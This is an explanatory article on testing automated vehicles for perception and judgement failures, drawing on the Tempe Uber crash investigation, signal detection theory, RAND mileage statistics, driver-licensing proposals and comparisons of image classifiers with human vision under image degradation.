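# Testing automated driving for perception and judgement failures with methods from human-performance research

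## How automated vehicles see and decide, and how human drivers are tested

An automated vehicle is a car, van or truck whose software does some or all of the driving. Developers and regulators judge these vehicles mostly by the miles they cover on public roads and the crashes they have there. A smaller body of research tests them with methods from the study of human performance. An experimenter changes one condition at a time, such as the light or the distance to a pedestrian, measures the vehicle's response, and compares it with an attentive person's. Understanding this research requires some knowledge of how driving software turns sensor readings into steering and braking, and of how psychologists and licensing authorities test people.

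### One pedestrian through the software

Driving software has to find the objects around the vehicle (perception), forecast what they will do (prediction) and choose the vehicle's path (planning). In the classical design, each job has its own module. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) describes a perception module that detects and classifies objects and estimates their positions and speeds, and a prediction module that projects their movements several seconds ahead.

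A fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, shows in unusual detail how these modules work, because the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, obtained the vehicle's records. On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo XC90 was travelling at about 45 mph when a woman pushing a bicycle walked across the road, away from any crosswalk. Uber had fitted the car with a developmental automated driving system, and an operator sat at the wheel to supervise it. The car carried eight radars, eleven cameras and one lidar, which measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses. For each object in the combined data, the software computed a speed and heading, kept a track (a record of successive positions) and assigned a class: vehicle, pedestrian, bicyclist or "other".

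The software's forecast of an object's path depended on the object's class. If the software classed an object in a traffic lane as a vehicle, it assumed that the object would continue along the lane, and used the object's track to refine that forecast. It treated an object classed as "other" as stationary. Whenever the class changed, the software ignored the old track and started a new forecast. The NTSB's timeline, shortened here, starts with the first detection.

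| Seconds before impact | Class | Forecast | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary | None |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary | None |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and other, alternating | Next lane and stationary, alternating | None |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | None |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane | None |
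| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | Plan to steer around |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path | Emergency; braking withheld |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path | Alert; gentle slowing |

The system first detected the object early enough for the car to stop. At 3.9 seconds before impact, the car was 243 feet (74 metres) from the point of collision. Calculations from the NTSB's figures suggest that it needed roughly 42 metres to stop within the limits Uber had set on automatic braking, so it could have started braking as late as about two seconds before impact. At that point, the software still classified the object as a bicycle and predicted that it would travel along the next lane. Each time the software had changed the object's classification, it had discarded the earlier tracking data, including the evidence that the object was moving sideways.

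Once the software predicted that the woman would be in front of the car, a deliberate delay before hard braking used up most of the remaining time. If avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 m/s², or changing the braking faster than 5 m/s³, the software waited one second while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. Uber told the NTSB it had worried that false alarms would cause extreme manoeuvres for no reason. After the one-second delay, the software would brake hard only if doing so could still prevent the collision. Here it could not, so the car sounded an alert and began to slow gently. Uber has since changed the software to keep an object's track when its class changes, and to brake fully even when that can only soften the impact. The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone, and listed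 Uber's inadequate assessment of safety risks as a contributing factor.

### End-to-end systems

The trouble in Tempe arose largely where one module passed its results to the next. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, describe such interfaces as brittle in general, because developers may tune a perception module to detection scores that have little to do with planning, and the summary it passes on may leave out information the planner needed. Errors also accumulate along the chain, as *PRISM* (2026) points out. End-to-end systems are meant to address these problems. Developers train the whole chain together, using errors in the final driving to adjust every earlier step. The earliest such systems mapped camera images straight to steering commands and were hard to debug. Most current designs keep some intermediate steps, such as detected objects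 or maps of occupied space. They are still end-to-end by Guan and colleagues' definition because training ties those steps to the final plan.

Companies disagree about how far to take this. According to Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Tesla, Wayve and Waabi are developing networks that turn raw sensor data into steering commands, in Tesla's case using only cameras. A Waymo vice president told Axios that pure end-to-end systems did not meet the company's safety bar. Axios also observed that the standards Waymo wants would favour Waymo, which has the longest record. Waymo's own design is intermediate. Its *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a network that fuses camera, lidar and radar data for quick reactions, and a vision-language model (which takes images and text and answers in text) that interprets rare scenes, such as a burning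 vehicle beside a lane that is physically clear. A third component forecasts the movements of other road users and generates the car's path, and a separate layer checks that path before the car follows it.

A modular system can produce a log that shows which step failed, like the one from the Tempe crash. If a single network turns camera images into steering, an outside tester has only the scene and the response to work with, and a psychologist studying a human driver has little more.

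### Driver assistance and automated driving

Most of the industry uses definitions from SAE, an engineering body. Its *J3016_202104 Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) sorts sustained automation into six levels, from 0 (none) to 5 (full). At level 1 a feature either steers or controls speed; at level 2 it does both at once. Both levels are driver assistance, and the human remains the driver "even if your feet are off the pedals", according to SAE's chart (2021). The level 2 driver must watch the road and be ready to take over at any time, according to the Alliance for Automotive Innovation's *Levels of Automation*. At levels 3 to 5 an automated driving system does the entire driving task while it is engaged. A level 3 system may still prompt the human to take over. A local driverless taxi is an example of level 4, and a level 5 system can drive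 everywhere in all conditions. Automatic emergency braking, which brakes without the driver when it predicts a collision, is outside this classification because it intervenes only for a moment, as ADAS & Autonomous Vehicle International reported from the 2021 revision.

An automated driving system below level 5 has an operational design domain, which is the range of roads, speeds, weather and light it is designed for. Uber limited its Tempe tests to mapped routes, speeds up to 45 mph and weather without heavy rain or snow, but set no limit on lighting. Uber's test Volvo also had the manufacturer's driver assistance, including a function meant to avoid hitting pedestrians, which switched off during tests of Uber's software. One car can therefore have two systems with different abilities, and a test result for one cannot be used to judge the other.

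### Tests of human drivers

Licensing authorities nearly everywhere test visual acuity, the ability to make out fine detail, by having candidates read high-contrast letters from a chart in good light. Most jurisdictions require about 20/40 in the better eye, according to *Visual Impairment and Driving in Older Adults*, which means reading at 20 feet what a person with normal sight reads at 40. Visual-field tests, also common in licensing, measure how far from the centre of gaze a person notices a target on a plain background. *Predictive Value of the Esterman Visual Field Test* notes that this leaves out clutter, how drivers divide attention between the centre and the edge of vision, and the head and eye movements some drivers use to make up for a gap in their field. Kobal and Hawlina (2022), in *Comparison of visual requirements and regulations for obtaining a driving license*, found that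 acuity was only weakly linked to accidents and that the right cut-off for the visual field was still unclear.

The useful field of view test restores some of the missing difficulty. *Development of peripheral vision tests for driver assessment* (Burns, Kremer and Baldock, 2005) describes a version in which a screen shows a picture for between 17 and 250 milliseconds. In the easiest part, the person says whether a shape in the centre was a car or a truck. The next part adds a second target 10, 20 or 30 degrees from the centre, which the person must also locate, and the hardest part surrounds that target with distracting triangles. The computer adjusts the display time according to the answers until it finds the duration at which the person is right 75% of the time.

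A hazard perception test measures anticipation rather than eyesight. In Great Britain, the candidate watches 14 clips of everyday road scenes and clicks when a hazard begins to develop, meaning that a driver would have to change speed or direction. *Hazard perception test* gives the official example of a parked car, which becomes a developing hazard when it signals and starts to pull out. Each hazard is worth up to five points, with more for an earlier click. According to *Hazard perception clips get a modern makeover*, from DVSA, the agency that runs the test, car drivers need 44 points out of 75 to pass, and the clips have been computer-generated since January 2015.

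Researchers use different versions of the hazard perception test. *The effects of orally ingested Delta-9-Tetrahydrocannabinol on drivers’ hazard perception* had participants click on the road user involved in the hazard and scored them on their average response time. *Effects of Sleep Deprivation and Hazard Types on the Visual Search Patterns* timed responses within a "hazard window", from the first sign of the hazard to the last moment at which braking or swerving could prevent a collision. *Hazard Perception and Prediction test* used clips that cut to black just as the hazard started to develop.

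In the on-road examination, an examiner rides along in ordinary traffic, directs the route and records faults. This is the only test in which the candidate's actions change what happens next. However, the examiner cannot control the traffic, so two candidates on the same route encounter different situations, and perhaps neither meets a child stepping out from behind a van.

### The psychometric curve and the detection threshold

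Psychophysics measures how detection changes as some physical property of the stimulus changes. Suppose an experimenter shows an observer, human or machine, a pedestrian on a dark road and varies the brightness of the clothing, with many trials at each level. The share of trials with a detection usually rises in an S shape, the psychometric curve. *Performance metrics for an application-driven selection and optimization of psychophysical sampling procedures* writes it as

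P(x) = γ + (1 − γ − λ) F(x; α, β)

Here x is the stimulus level and F is an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1. The parameter α sets where along the scale the curve rises, and β sets how steeply. The guess rate γ is the share of positive or correct answers when there is no usable stimulus. The lapse rate λ is the share of trials that still fail however strong the stimulus is.

The detection threshold is the stimulus level at which the observer answers correctly at a chosen rate. With a yes-or-no answer and no guessing, that rate is commonly 50%. With two alternatives, such as car or truck, guessing alone gives 50%, so the halfway point between guessing and a perfect score is 75%. The useful field of view test uses this 75% rate.

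The threshold describes only part of the curve. If the slope is steep, a small loss of light can take a detector from near-certain detection to almost none. Lapses, or misses of clearly visible targets, also matter, perhaps more for machines than for people. *Repeatability of Foveal Sensitivity Measured Using Adaptive Optics Microperimetry*, a study of human eyesight, capped the lapse rate at 1% when fitting its curves. Nobody can assume such a cap for a driving system, which may miss a brightly lit person because of an odd posture or an unfamiliar object in the person's hands.

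### Signal detection theory

An observer can lower its measured threshold by reporting pedestrians more readily, including when there are none. Signal detection theory separates this readiness from the ability to tell whether a pedestrian is there. It assumes that evidence is noisy, so an empty road sometimes looks a little like a road with a pedestrian on it, and vice versa. The observer reports a pedestrian whenever the evidence passes a set level, called the criterion. If a pedestrian is there, the result is a hit or a miss; if not, it is a false alarm or a correct rejection.

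The ability to tell the two situations apart is the sensitivity, d':

d' = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so that z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.98) is about 2.05. A d' of 0 means that the observer cannot distinguish a person from an empty road. The d' formula treats the evidence in both situations as bell curves of equal width, as *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* explains. The criterion is c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)], and a positive c means that the observer is reluctant to report a target. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) applies both measures to language models and counts acting when one should as a hit, which for a vehicle means braking when it should.

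Two hypothetical pedestrian detectors are tested on the same 1,000 scenes, half of which contain a pedestrian. Detector A misses 100 pedestrians and brakes unnecessarily 10 times, while Detector B misses 10 and brakes unnecessarily 100 times.

| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 0.80 | 0.98 |
| False-alarm rate | 0.02 | 0.20 |
| Accuracy | 89% | 89% |
| d' | 2.90 | 2.90 |
| c | +0.61 | −0.61 |
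| Accuracy if 1 scene in 100 has a pedestrian | 97.8% | 80.2% |

The two detectors are equally good at telling a person from an empty road and differ only in their criterion. Equal accuracy does not guarantee equal sensitivity, since a detector with 55 misses and 55 false alarms would also score 89% but have a d' of only 2.45. The last row is more worrying for road safety because most stretches of road have nobody on them, and on such roads the detector that misses one person in five scores higher on plain accuracy.

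The best criterion depends on how common the target is and how harmful each kind of error is, as *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) sets out. If one scene in 100 contains a pedestrian, the standard formula makes A's setting best when a miss is about 17 times as harmful as a needless stop, and B's best when a miss is about 570 times as harmful. Needless stops can cause harm because a following driver may run into the back of the car. Uber made this kind of choice at the braking stage with its one-second delay. The British hazard test handles the problem crudely. It has no penalty for a single wrong click, but a candidate who clicks continuously or in a pattern scores zero.

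### Blind spots, perceptual failures and judgement failures

"Blind spot" here means a condition in which a system fails systematically although its average performance is good. (The "blind spot warning" on SAE's chart refers instead to the area a mirror misses.) Such conditions are easy to miss in an average. If one pedestrian in fifty is pushing a bicycle, a detector that misses all of them but detects everyone else still has a hit rate of 98%.

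Automated vehicles can fail in perception or in judgement. In a perceptual failure, the system doesn't detect a road user, or detects them too late to act. In a judgement failure, it detects something in time but misinterprets it, predicts its movement wrongly or chooses a bad response. Research on human drivers makes a similar distinction. *Exploring hazard anticipation and stress while driving* describes a driver as having to detect a hazard, then understand what makes it hazardous and anticipate how it will move.

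The line between perception and judgement failures does not follow the boundaries between software modules. The Tempe crash counts as a judgement failure because radar registered the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, even though the shifting classifications came from the perception module. A longer-range sensor would not have fixed the problem. A tester without logs can often tell the two kinds of failure apart by making the pedestrian easier to see and changing nothing else. If the vehicle then brakes in time, perception was probably the limit. If it still drives on, judgement is more likely at fault.

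## What road mileage can show, and the case for a driver's test

Americans drive nearly three trillion miles a year, and in 2013 crashes killed 1.09 people for every 100 million of those miles. Although many people die in total, deaths are so rare per mile that a company would need to log an enormous number of miles to show that its automated driving system causes fewer of them. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, calculated how many miles this would take.

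### The RAND calculation

The calculation starts with the best possible case, a test fleet that never has a fatal crash. If the chance of a death in any one mile is F, the chance of driving n miles without one is (1 − F)ⁿ. Once that chance falls below 5% for a fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers, a clean record supports the claim, at 95% confidence, that the real fleet is no more dangerous than they are. Solving for n gives

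n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − F) ≈ ln(20) / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance. A single death during the test would raise the required distance to about 435 million miles.

Most people want driverless cars to be safer than human drivers, and showing that takes much longer. Kalra and Paddock gave these mileages, all at 95% confidence, for three kinds of event:

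| Claim about the fleet | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the human rate, with no events at all | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Rate known to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate 20% below the human rate | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The last row also requires an 80% chance of detecting the improvement if it is real. Its formula is

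n = λ [(1.645 + 0.842) / (H − λ)]²

where H is the human rate and λ is the fleet's. Because the difference between the two rates is squared, small improvements are extremely expensive to confirm. An improvement of 5% in the death rate would take 215 billion miles.

Even these figures are optimistic, because the formula treats the human rate as exactly known. Drivers fail to report many crashes, perhaps 60% of them by one estimate that the RAND report cites. The human rate also changes over time, and fell from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013. Companies also keep changing their software, so a long record includes miles driven with versions no longer in use.

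### What larger fleets have changed

In 2016 no known fleet had as many as 100 automated cars. Driverless taxi companies now run far more. A fleet of 2,000 cars that each drive 100 miles a day would cover 73 million miles a year. It could show a 20% reduction in reported crashes within a year, and the same reduction in injuries in a little over two years. For deaths it would still need about 150 years. If the cars halved the death rate, the formula gives roughly 1.1 billion miles, or 15 years.

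Mileage can therefore now support claims about common types of crash, and operators publish crash rates based on it. But the crash rate of a driverless taxi that stays on mapped city streets should be compared with that of human drivers on similar streets. The RAND benchmark is too broad for this comparison because it covers every American road and every kind of motor vehicle, including motorcycles, whose riders die at about 20 times the overall rate per mile.

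The growing record has already changed the public argument. *AI vs. Human Drivers* (Schneier, December 2025) presents two opposing views. A neurosurgeon writing in the New York Times had called driverless cars a "public health breakthrough" and compared them to a drug so effective that doctors end the trial early. A co-author of a forthcoming book replied, in effect, that regulators would have halted a drug trial with so many deaths. Schneier found both arguments compelling and pointed readers to the RAND work. A developer of autonomous shuttles, writing for the World Economic Forum in 2018, had already proposed drug testing as a model for the industry.

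The second argument is weaker than it looks, because a count of deaths means little without a comparison. Investigators judge a drug by whether treated patients do worse than untreated ones. But the neurosurgeon's version also omits the fact that a drug that helps patients on average can harm those with a particular condition, and doctors have to look for that group separately.

### Why an average hides a blind spot

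Suppose an automated driving system encounters some condition once in 100,000 miles, such as a person wheeling a loaded bicycle across an unlit road, and fails one time in ten. Over ten million road miles, it would encounter the condition about 100 times and fail about ten times. Most of these failures would probably not cause a collision, because the person stops or the car passes behind them. If one failure in ten ends in a crash, the condition adds ten crashes per 100 million miles. A fleet that would otherwise have 95 crashes over that distance, half the human figure of 190, would have 105. It would still look much safer than human drivers despite having a serious blind spot.

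People may never trace the ten failures to their common cause, because the failures happen months apart, in different cars and perhaps different cities. An engineer might file one under poor lighting, another under cyclists and a third under late braking.

An experimenter who suspects that the condition causes failures can stage it instead of waiting for it to occur on the road. If the system fails in 10% of encounters, the chance of seeing at least one failure in 30 trials is 1 − 0.9³⁰, or about 96%. A car would have to drive about three million miles on public roads to meet the condition 30 times.

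Staged tests have limits too. Thirty trials without a failure show, at 95% confidence, only that the failure rate is below about 9.5%. Getting that figure below 1% takes 299 trials without a failure, by the same formula that gives 275 million miles for deaths. The trials also need small variations, such as in walking speed and clothing, because repeating an identical scene may only repeat the same result. The hardest part is thinking of the condition beforehand. Road driving can reveal failures that nobody imagined, but sometimes people die in the process, as in Tempe, where a death and a federal investigation brought the weakness in Uber's software to public attention.

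### Proposals to test machines as drivers

A licensing test is a list of conditions chosen in advance, and researchers have been proposing one for automated vehicles for more than a decade. In *Should We Require Licensing Tests and Graduated Licensing for Self-Driving Vehicles?* (2015), Sivak and Schoettle of the University of Michigan pointed out how little could be learned from the mileage of the time. Google's cars had covered 1.2 million miles, but outsiders did not know how many of those were at night or on limited-access roads. All the mileage Google had disclosed came from in and around Mountain View and Austin, which it had mapped in detail.

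Sivak and Schoettle then went through what a human candidate has to show. They expected computer vision to pass even a strict acuity test in good weather, but not to cope with snow or, in some prototypes, rain. Traffic rules are fairly easy to program, but people routinely break them, and a car that merges at exactly the speed limit into faster traffic can be a danger. Sivak and Schoettle left open whether a car would pass its test by obeying the law or by breaking it, and any examiner who scores a machine on ordinary roads still has to decide.

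Sivak and Schoettle's most useful observation is that no American licensing authority tests whether candidates can recognise a downed power line or a flooded road, presumably because all humans are good at this. Computers in 2015 were not, and Sivak and Schoettle cited as evidence the distorted-text puzzles that websites used to keep automated programs out. Machine vision has improved greatly since then, so the puzzles are now weak evidence, but licensing tests for human drivers still omit this skill.

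They also considered graduated licensing, under which new drivers start with restrictions, such as no driving alone at night, and earn a full licence through experience. They thought this made little sense for machines, because a teenager who drives by day gets better prepared to drive at night, whereas a car either has the sensors and software for darkness or lacks them. This distinction is too sharp, since a detector's performance usually declines gradually as the light fades, and developers do use data from one setting to improve driving in another. Their practical suggestion is still reasonable. A manufacturer confident in its car except at night and in snow could take a limited test, receive a licence that excludes both conditions, and return for the full test once it had better hardware or software.

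The idea soon reached a wider audience. EE Times' *When Your Teenage Robot Can Drive* (2019) mentioned a New York Times op-ed from about three years earlier whose title was the question of why a 16-year-old needs a licence and a self-driving car does not.

Missy Cummings, a former fighter pilot who was directing a laboratory on humans and autonomy at Duke University, argued for tests on similar grounds. After the fatal crashes in Tempe and California in March 2018, she told congressional staff that the sensors on these cars could not reliably identify other road users (Duke Today, 2018). She wanted authorities to certify cars as they certify people, by their performance on an agreed set of tests. "We don't certify drivers' brains cell by cell", she said in an interview with Martin (2018), in *When Will Autonomous Vehicles be Safe Enough?* She proposed an especially strict vision test for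 early driverless cars, to be relaxed as the sensors improved.

Cummings also told Martin that she would accept a reliable 10% improvement on human drivers. Confirming an improvement of that size in the death rate would take about 51 billion miles of driving, by the RAND formula. Holding companies to such a standard before their cars are widespread would therefore require evidence other than road mileage.

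*Vision test for autonomous cars* (Klose, 2021) describes tests at Empa, a Swiss federal research institute, in which a Lexus with a camera, a lidar and a radar drove laps of a 180-metre track, past the same lab windows and five tin rubbish bins. Because the scene hardly changed, the researchers could see how each sensor's readings varied with the conditions and when a sensor made mistakes or failed. The Swiss roads office helped to fund the work because it wanted to check ageing vehicles periodically without relying on their manufacturers, much as professional drivers must retake eye tests. Meanwhile, the national metrology institute examined the same sensors in a laboratory.

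Like the letter chart in a driver's test, this kind of test is a necessary and easy check. It would find a lidar that had deteriorated after years of use, but it would not have found the software fault in Tempe.

Vision scientists Kondyli and Bhatt (2021) make a more ambitious proposal in *Evaluating Artificial Vision in AI Systems*, a conference abstract in the journal Perception. They suggest describing everyday traffic scenes by the properties that make them hard for people. These include clutter, symmetry and motion, as well as how road users communicate through gestures, glances and head movements. The researchers would recreate the scenes in virtual reality, vary them, and record where people look and how they drive. This would produce a graded set of scenes with human results, on which an experimenter could then test a machine. The abstract is a plan and contains no results from a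 driving system.

EMSNow's *Two European Research Groups Launch Certification Systems for AI* announced that the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence and the inspection company TÜV SÜD planned to develop a "roadworthiness test" for driving algorithms. According to Fortune (2024), Europe and China already put automated vehicles through basic third-party tests, while the United States lets companies certify themselves. Henry Liu complained about this, and has since had a licence-style test developed at the University of Michigan.

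Some of the enthusiasm for a driver's test is about public confidence. Pfotenhauer, Wentland and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Driver's licenses for autonomous systems* that familiar routines such as driving exams may build trust better than technical checklists do. They may well be right, but this is as much a reason for caution as for using exams. If people trust a driving exam because they remember their own, they may trust a machine that passes one more than the result justifies.

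### What an examiner takes for granted

A human driving test is short. The examiner watches the candidate handle a few junctions and perhaps a difficult cyclist, and the authority then lets that person drive for decades in conditions the test didn't cover. To the extent that this works, it works because the examiner can assume that anyone old enough to take the test already knows that water can be deep, that a child may be following a ball into the road, and that a woman pushing a bicycle will keep walking. The test only has to check the additional knowledge and skills that driving requires.

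A machine may not have this understanding, and performing well at junctions is no evidence that it does. An examiner would not think to check whether a human candidate forgets which way a pedestrian was walking, as Uber's software did in Tempe. Critics with a background in safety-critical software conclude that a driving exam can show that a system is unsafe, but not that it is safe.

Military aviation has faced the same difficulty. *Certifying an Autonomous System to Complete Tasks Currently Reserved for Qualified Pilots*, a study from the University of Maryland, contrasts how the US Navy approves aircraft with how it approves pilots. Engineers analyse the aircraft's risks, whereas qualifying a pilot is "largely a trust process", in which a commanding officer relies on the pilot's judgement when something unexpected happens. An autonomous aircraft has no pilot for the officer to trust in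 this way.

### How well the tests work on people

The objection depends on the assumption that tests for human drivers work reasonably well. The evidence for that is mixed, and it is weakest for the eyesight tests that the law most often requires.

Grundler and Strasburger (2020), in *Visual attention outperforms visual-perceptual parameters required by law*, tested 84 German drivers aged 60 and over. They measured acuity, visual field and contrast sensitivity, then gave the drivers a set of computerised psychological tests. One test measured divided attention by having drivers keep a moving target on track while watching for signals at the edge of vision. Each participant also drove a 20-kilometre route in real traffic while a driving instructor and a psychologist scored 134 observations, and the two raters' scores agreed closely.

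Acuity and visual field together accounted for about 18% of the variation in driving scores. Two measures of attention accounted for about 30%, and all four measures together for about 39%. In the model that sorted drivers into fit and possibly unfit, the eyesight measures added nothing significant once attention was included.

Even so, the combined tests were poor at finding bad drivers. They passed 93% of the good drivers but identified only 11 of the 25 whose driving might have failed a licensing test. They classified three of the seven most dangerous drivers as fit. In signal detection terms, the tests had a d' of about 1.4 and a criterion of about +0.8, so they were only moderately sensitive and were biased towards passing drivers.

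The maker of the psychological tests supplied them for the study, and the psychologist who rated the driving had also run the laboratory session, so those ratings were not blind. A more important limitation is that every participant already met the legal standard for acuity, and the researchers had excluded three people with significant visual-field loss. The study shows that small differences in eyesight are a poor guide to driving among people who see well enough to hold a licence, but it does not show that a nearly blind person could drive.

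A good score on a test drive may not mean fewer crashes either. Grundler and Strasburger summarise a review by Owsley and McGwin that found little evidence of a link between the two. The review also found that visual acuity mostly had no significant relationship with collisions. Results for the visual field were inconsistent. One study of 10,000 drivers found more crashes and violations among people with severe field loss in both eyes, while several others found no connection. Contrast sensitivity predicted crashes among people with cataracts but not in the general population.

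Tests of interpretation have done somewhat better. Grundler and Strasburger also describe an American study that compared older drivers' test results with their crashes and traffic violations. Of the mental tests, by far the best predictor was recognising a figure from an incomplete drawing. Drivers do something similar when they recognise a pedestrian from a pair of legs beneath a parked van. A hazard perception test is closer still to driving, but researchers also need to check that people who score badly on it go on to have more crashes, not just that experienced drivers score better than beginners.

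None of this evidence applies to machines. Tests of divided attention distinguish good drivers from bad ones because human attention is limited, and Sivak and Schoettle pointed out that an automated vehicle doesn't have that limit even in its first mile. A computer might get a perfect score on the best test available for human drivers and still drive into floodwater.

### A longer test, aimed at machine weaknesses

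Defenders of testing can accept most of the objection and still want a test. An examiner who cannot assume ordinary understanding has to test for it, which makes the test much longer than the human version. Suppose an examiner chose 40 conditions and wanted to show a failure rate below 1% in each. At 299 trials without a failure per condition, the test would require nearly 12,000 trials, or about 1,000 hours for one car if each trial took five minutes.

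No licensing authority could do that for every teenager. It is affordable for automated cars because thousands of them run the same software, so one result applies to them all. A fault in that software would also affect every car, which is a good reason to spend the money.

A test result applies only to the version of the software that was tested. Speaking to Martin in 2018, Cummings raised the question of whether a car should retake the test when a new model comes out or after every over-the-air update, and said that nobody had the answer. The question is harder still for software that keeps learning in use, since its response to the same scene can change without a formal update. IDA's *A Framework for Evidence-Based Licensure of Adaptive Autonomous Systems* (2016), written for the US Department of Defense, concluded that testing such systems comprehensively is impractical or impossible,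 and looked at licensing based on accumulated evidence instead. For road vehicles, a sensible compromise might be a short set of trials after each update and the full test after any major change. The examiner would also have to keep some of the scenes secret, or developers could tune their software to pass them.

Someone will eventually have to check whether the test predicts crashes, as researchers have tried to do with tests for human drivers. The mileage of large fleets would help, because it supplies crash rates to compare with the test scores. But there are only a handful of driverless systems, and a correlation across five or six companies would prove very little. Comparing successive versions of one company's software would give more data, if the company released that data.

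The choice of test conditions matters more than the number of trials. Flooded roads and downed power lines were educated guesses about what a computer would find difficult. A better list would come from measuring where machine vision fails but human vision succeeds, with the same lighting, distance and part of the pedestrian hidden.

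## Laboratory comparisons of machine vision with human vision

The most direct way to find such conditions is to show people and software the same pictures, degrade the pictures step by step, and record where each begins to fail. Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022), in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, made this comparison into a test with a pass mark. Under their rule, a change to a picture that does not affect what people recognise in it should not affect what the software recognises either.

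### A limit set by human eyesight

To choose the changes, Hu and colleagues started from CV-HAZOP, a checklist of hazards in computer vision that covers everything from the light source to the camera. They removed the entries that a single altered picture cannot represent, such as changes over time, which left 954 of 1,470. Of 50 image changes in two public collections, they kept those that matched a hazard on the list and could be varied smoothly, then picked eight, each for a different hazard. Defocus blur, for example, represents a camera that is out of focus.

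They also needed a common scale for how badly each change damages a picture. The settings in the image software do not provide one, because brightening a dark picture may reveal a car, while brightening a pale one by the same amount may wash the car out. Hu and colleagues used Visual Information Fidelity (VIF), an existing formula that estimates how much of the original's visual information survives in the altered version. They defined the visual change as

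Δv = 1 − VIF

and set Δv to 0 where people could not see the change or where it improved the picture. At the other end of the scale, a Δv of 1 means that none of the information survives.

About 2,000 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, then looked at pictures for 200 milliseconds each and said whether they had seen a car. A burst of visual noise followed each picture to stop the brain from processing it further. Each of the eight changes was tested with 1,000 pairs of an original and an altered picture, and five people judged every picture, which gave 80,000 answers. Nobody saw two versions of the same picture.

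The researchers sorted the answers by Δv and looked for the level at which people did significantly worse than on the original pictures. They did this separately for accuracy and consistency, meaning how often the answer for an altered picture matched the answer for the original.

| Change | Accuracy limit (Δv) | Consistency limit (Δv) |
|---|---|---|
| Defocus blur | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| JPEG compression | 0.94 | 0.94 |
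| Gaussian noise (random speckle) | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Brightness | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Frost | 0.84 | 0.91 |
| Red, green and blue levels | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| Contrast | 0.77 | 0.28 |
| Colour jitter | 0.48 | 0.48 |

People tolerate a great deal of damage to a picture, at least when they only have to spot a car. The contrast result is odd because answers started to change at 0.28, although accuracy held steady up to 0.77. New mistakes and new correct answers may have cancelled out. The changes may also reflect disagreement between people, since different people judged the original and altered pictures.

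Each limit leads to a requirement for the software. To check "correctness-preservation" for frost, a tester adds random amounts of artificial frost to a set of pictures, keeping Δv at or below 0.84. The software must be at least as accurate on these pictures as on the clear ones. To check "prediction-preservation", the tester allows Δv up to 0.91 and measures the share of pictures that the software labels the same as it did without frost. This share must be at least as high as it is when the frost is barely visible. The second check does not require correct labels, so a company could run it on unlabelled footage from the road.

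### How 13 image classifiers did

Hu and colleagues tested 13 image classifiers, programs that assign a label to a whole picture. Some were trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and others on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny, blurry images for which the researchers measured human limits separately. None of the 13 met the requirements at 95% confidence. The frost results below are for the models whose accuracy fell least and most in each collection.

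| Model | Pictures | Errors on clear pictures | Errors with frost people tolerate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNeXt-101, specially trained | ImageNet | 0.26% | 0.46% |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 0.43% | 0.93% |
| AugMix WideResNet | CIFAR-10 | 0.45% | 2.35% |
| RLAT | CIFAR-10 | 0.52% | 5.86% |

ResNet-50 lost only half a percentage point of accuracy, but its errors more than doubled. RLAT made 11 times as many errors as before.

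The pass rule is much stricter for machines than for people, so the failure of all 13 models is less serious than it sounds. The human limit is the point at which the evidence of a decline becomes significant, so a slight decline below that point does not count. A model passes only if there is 95% confidence that its accuracy has not declined at all. A model exactly as accurate on frosted pictures as on clear ones would pass only about one time in 20. The rule is too lenient in another respect, because it compares each model only with its own performance on clear pictures. A model that is bad at recognising cars in good weather can therefore pass by being equally bad in frost.

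The usual benchmarks, ImageNet-C and CIFAR-10-C, alter each picture at five fixed strengths. For frost, blur and noise on ImageNet pictures, those strengths cover less than the range that people tolerate, and for brightness they go beyond it. The model rankings changed when Hu and colleagues tested the whole range that people tolerate. For JPEG compression, RLAT ranked first of seven models on the benchmark but fifth on the accuracy requirement. A related model came second on both measures but last on consistency, because it was often right overall but gave different labels to the same picture before and after compression. A vehicle with that fault might recognise a car in one frame and miss it in the next.

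### A larger study with newer models

Some of the same researchers repeated the exercise on a larger scale. Shen, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance*, used 14 changes, 7,718 participants and 21 models. Participants again saw each picture for 200 milliseconds, but now had to choose among 16 categories. Instead of looking for a single limit, the researchers drew a curve of accuracy against Δv for people and another for each model, and compared the areas under them:

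Human-relative index = 1 − (area where people lead the model) / (area under the human curve)

An index of 1 means the model is at least as accurate as the average person at every level of damage. No model reached 1 for accuracy. The gap between models and people was largest for the various kinds of blur. Vision transformers, a newer type of network than the ones that dominated the 2022 study, came closest to people, and the best of them outperformed people under very heavy noise.

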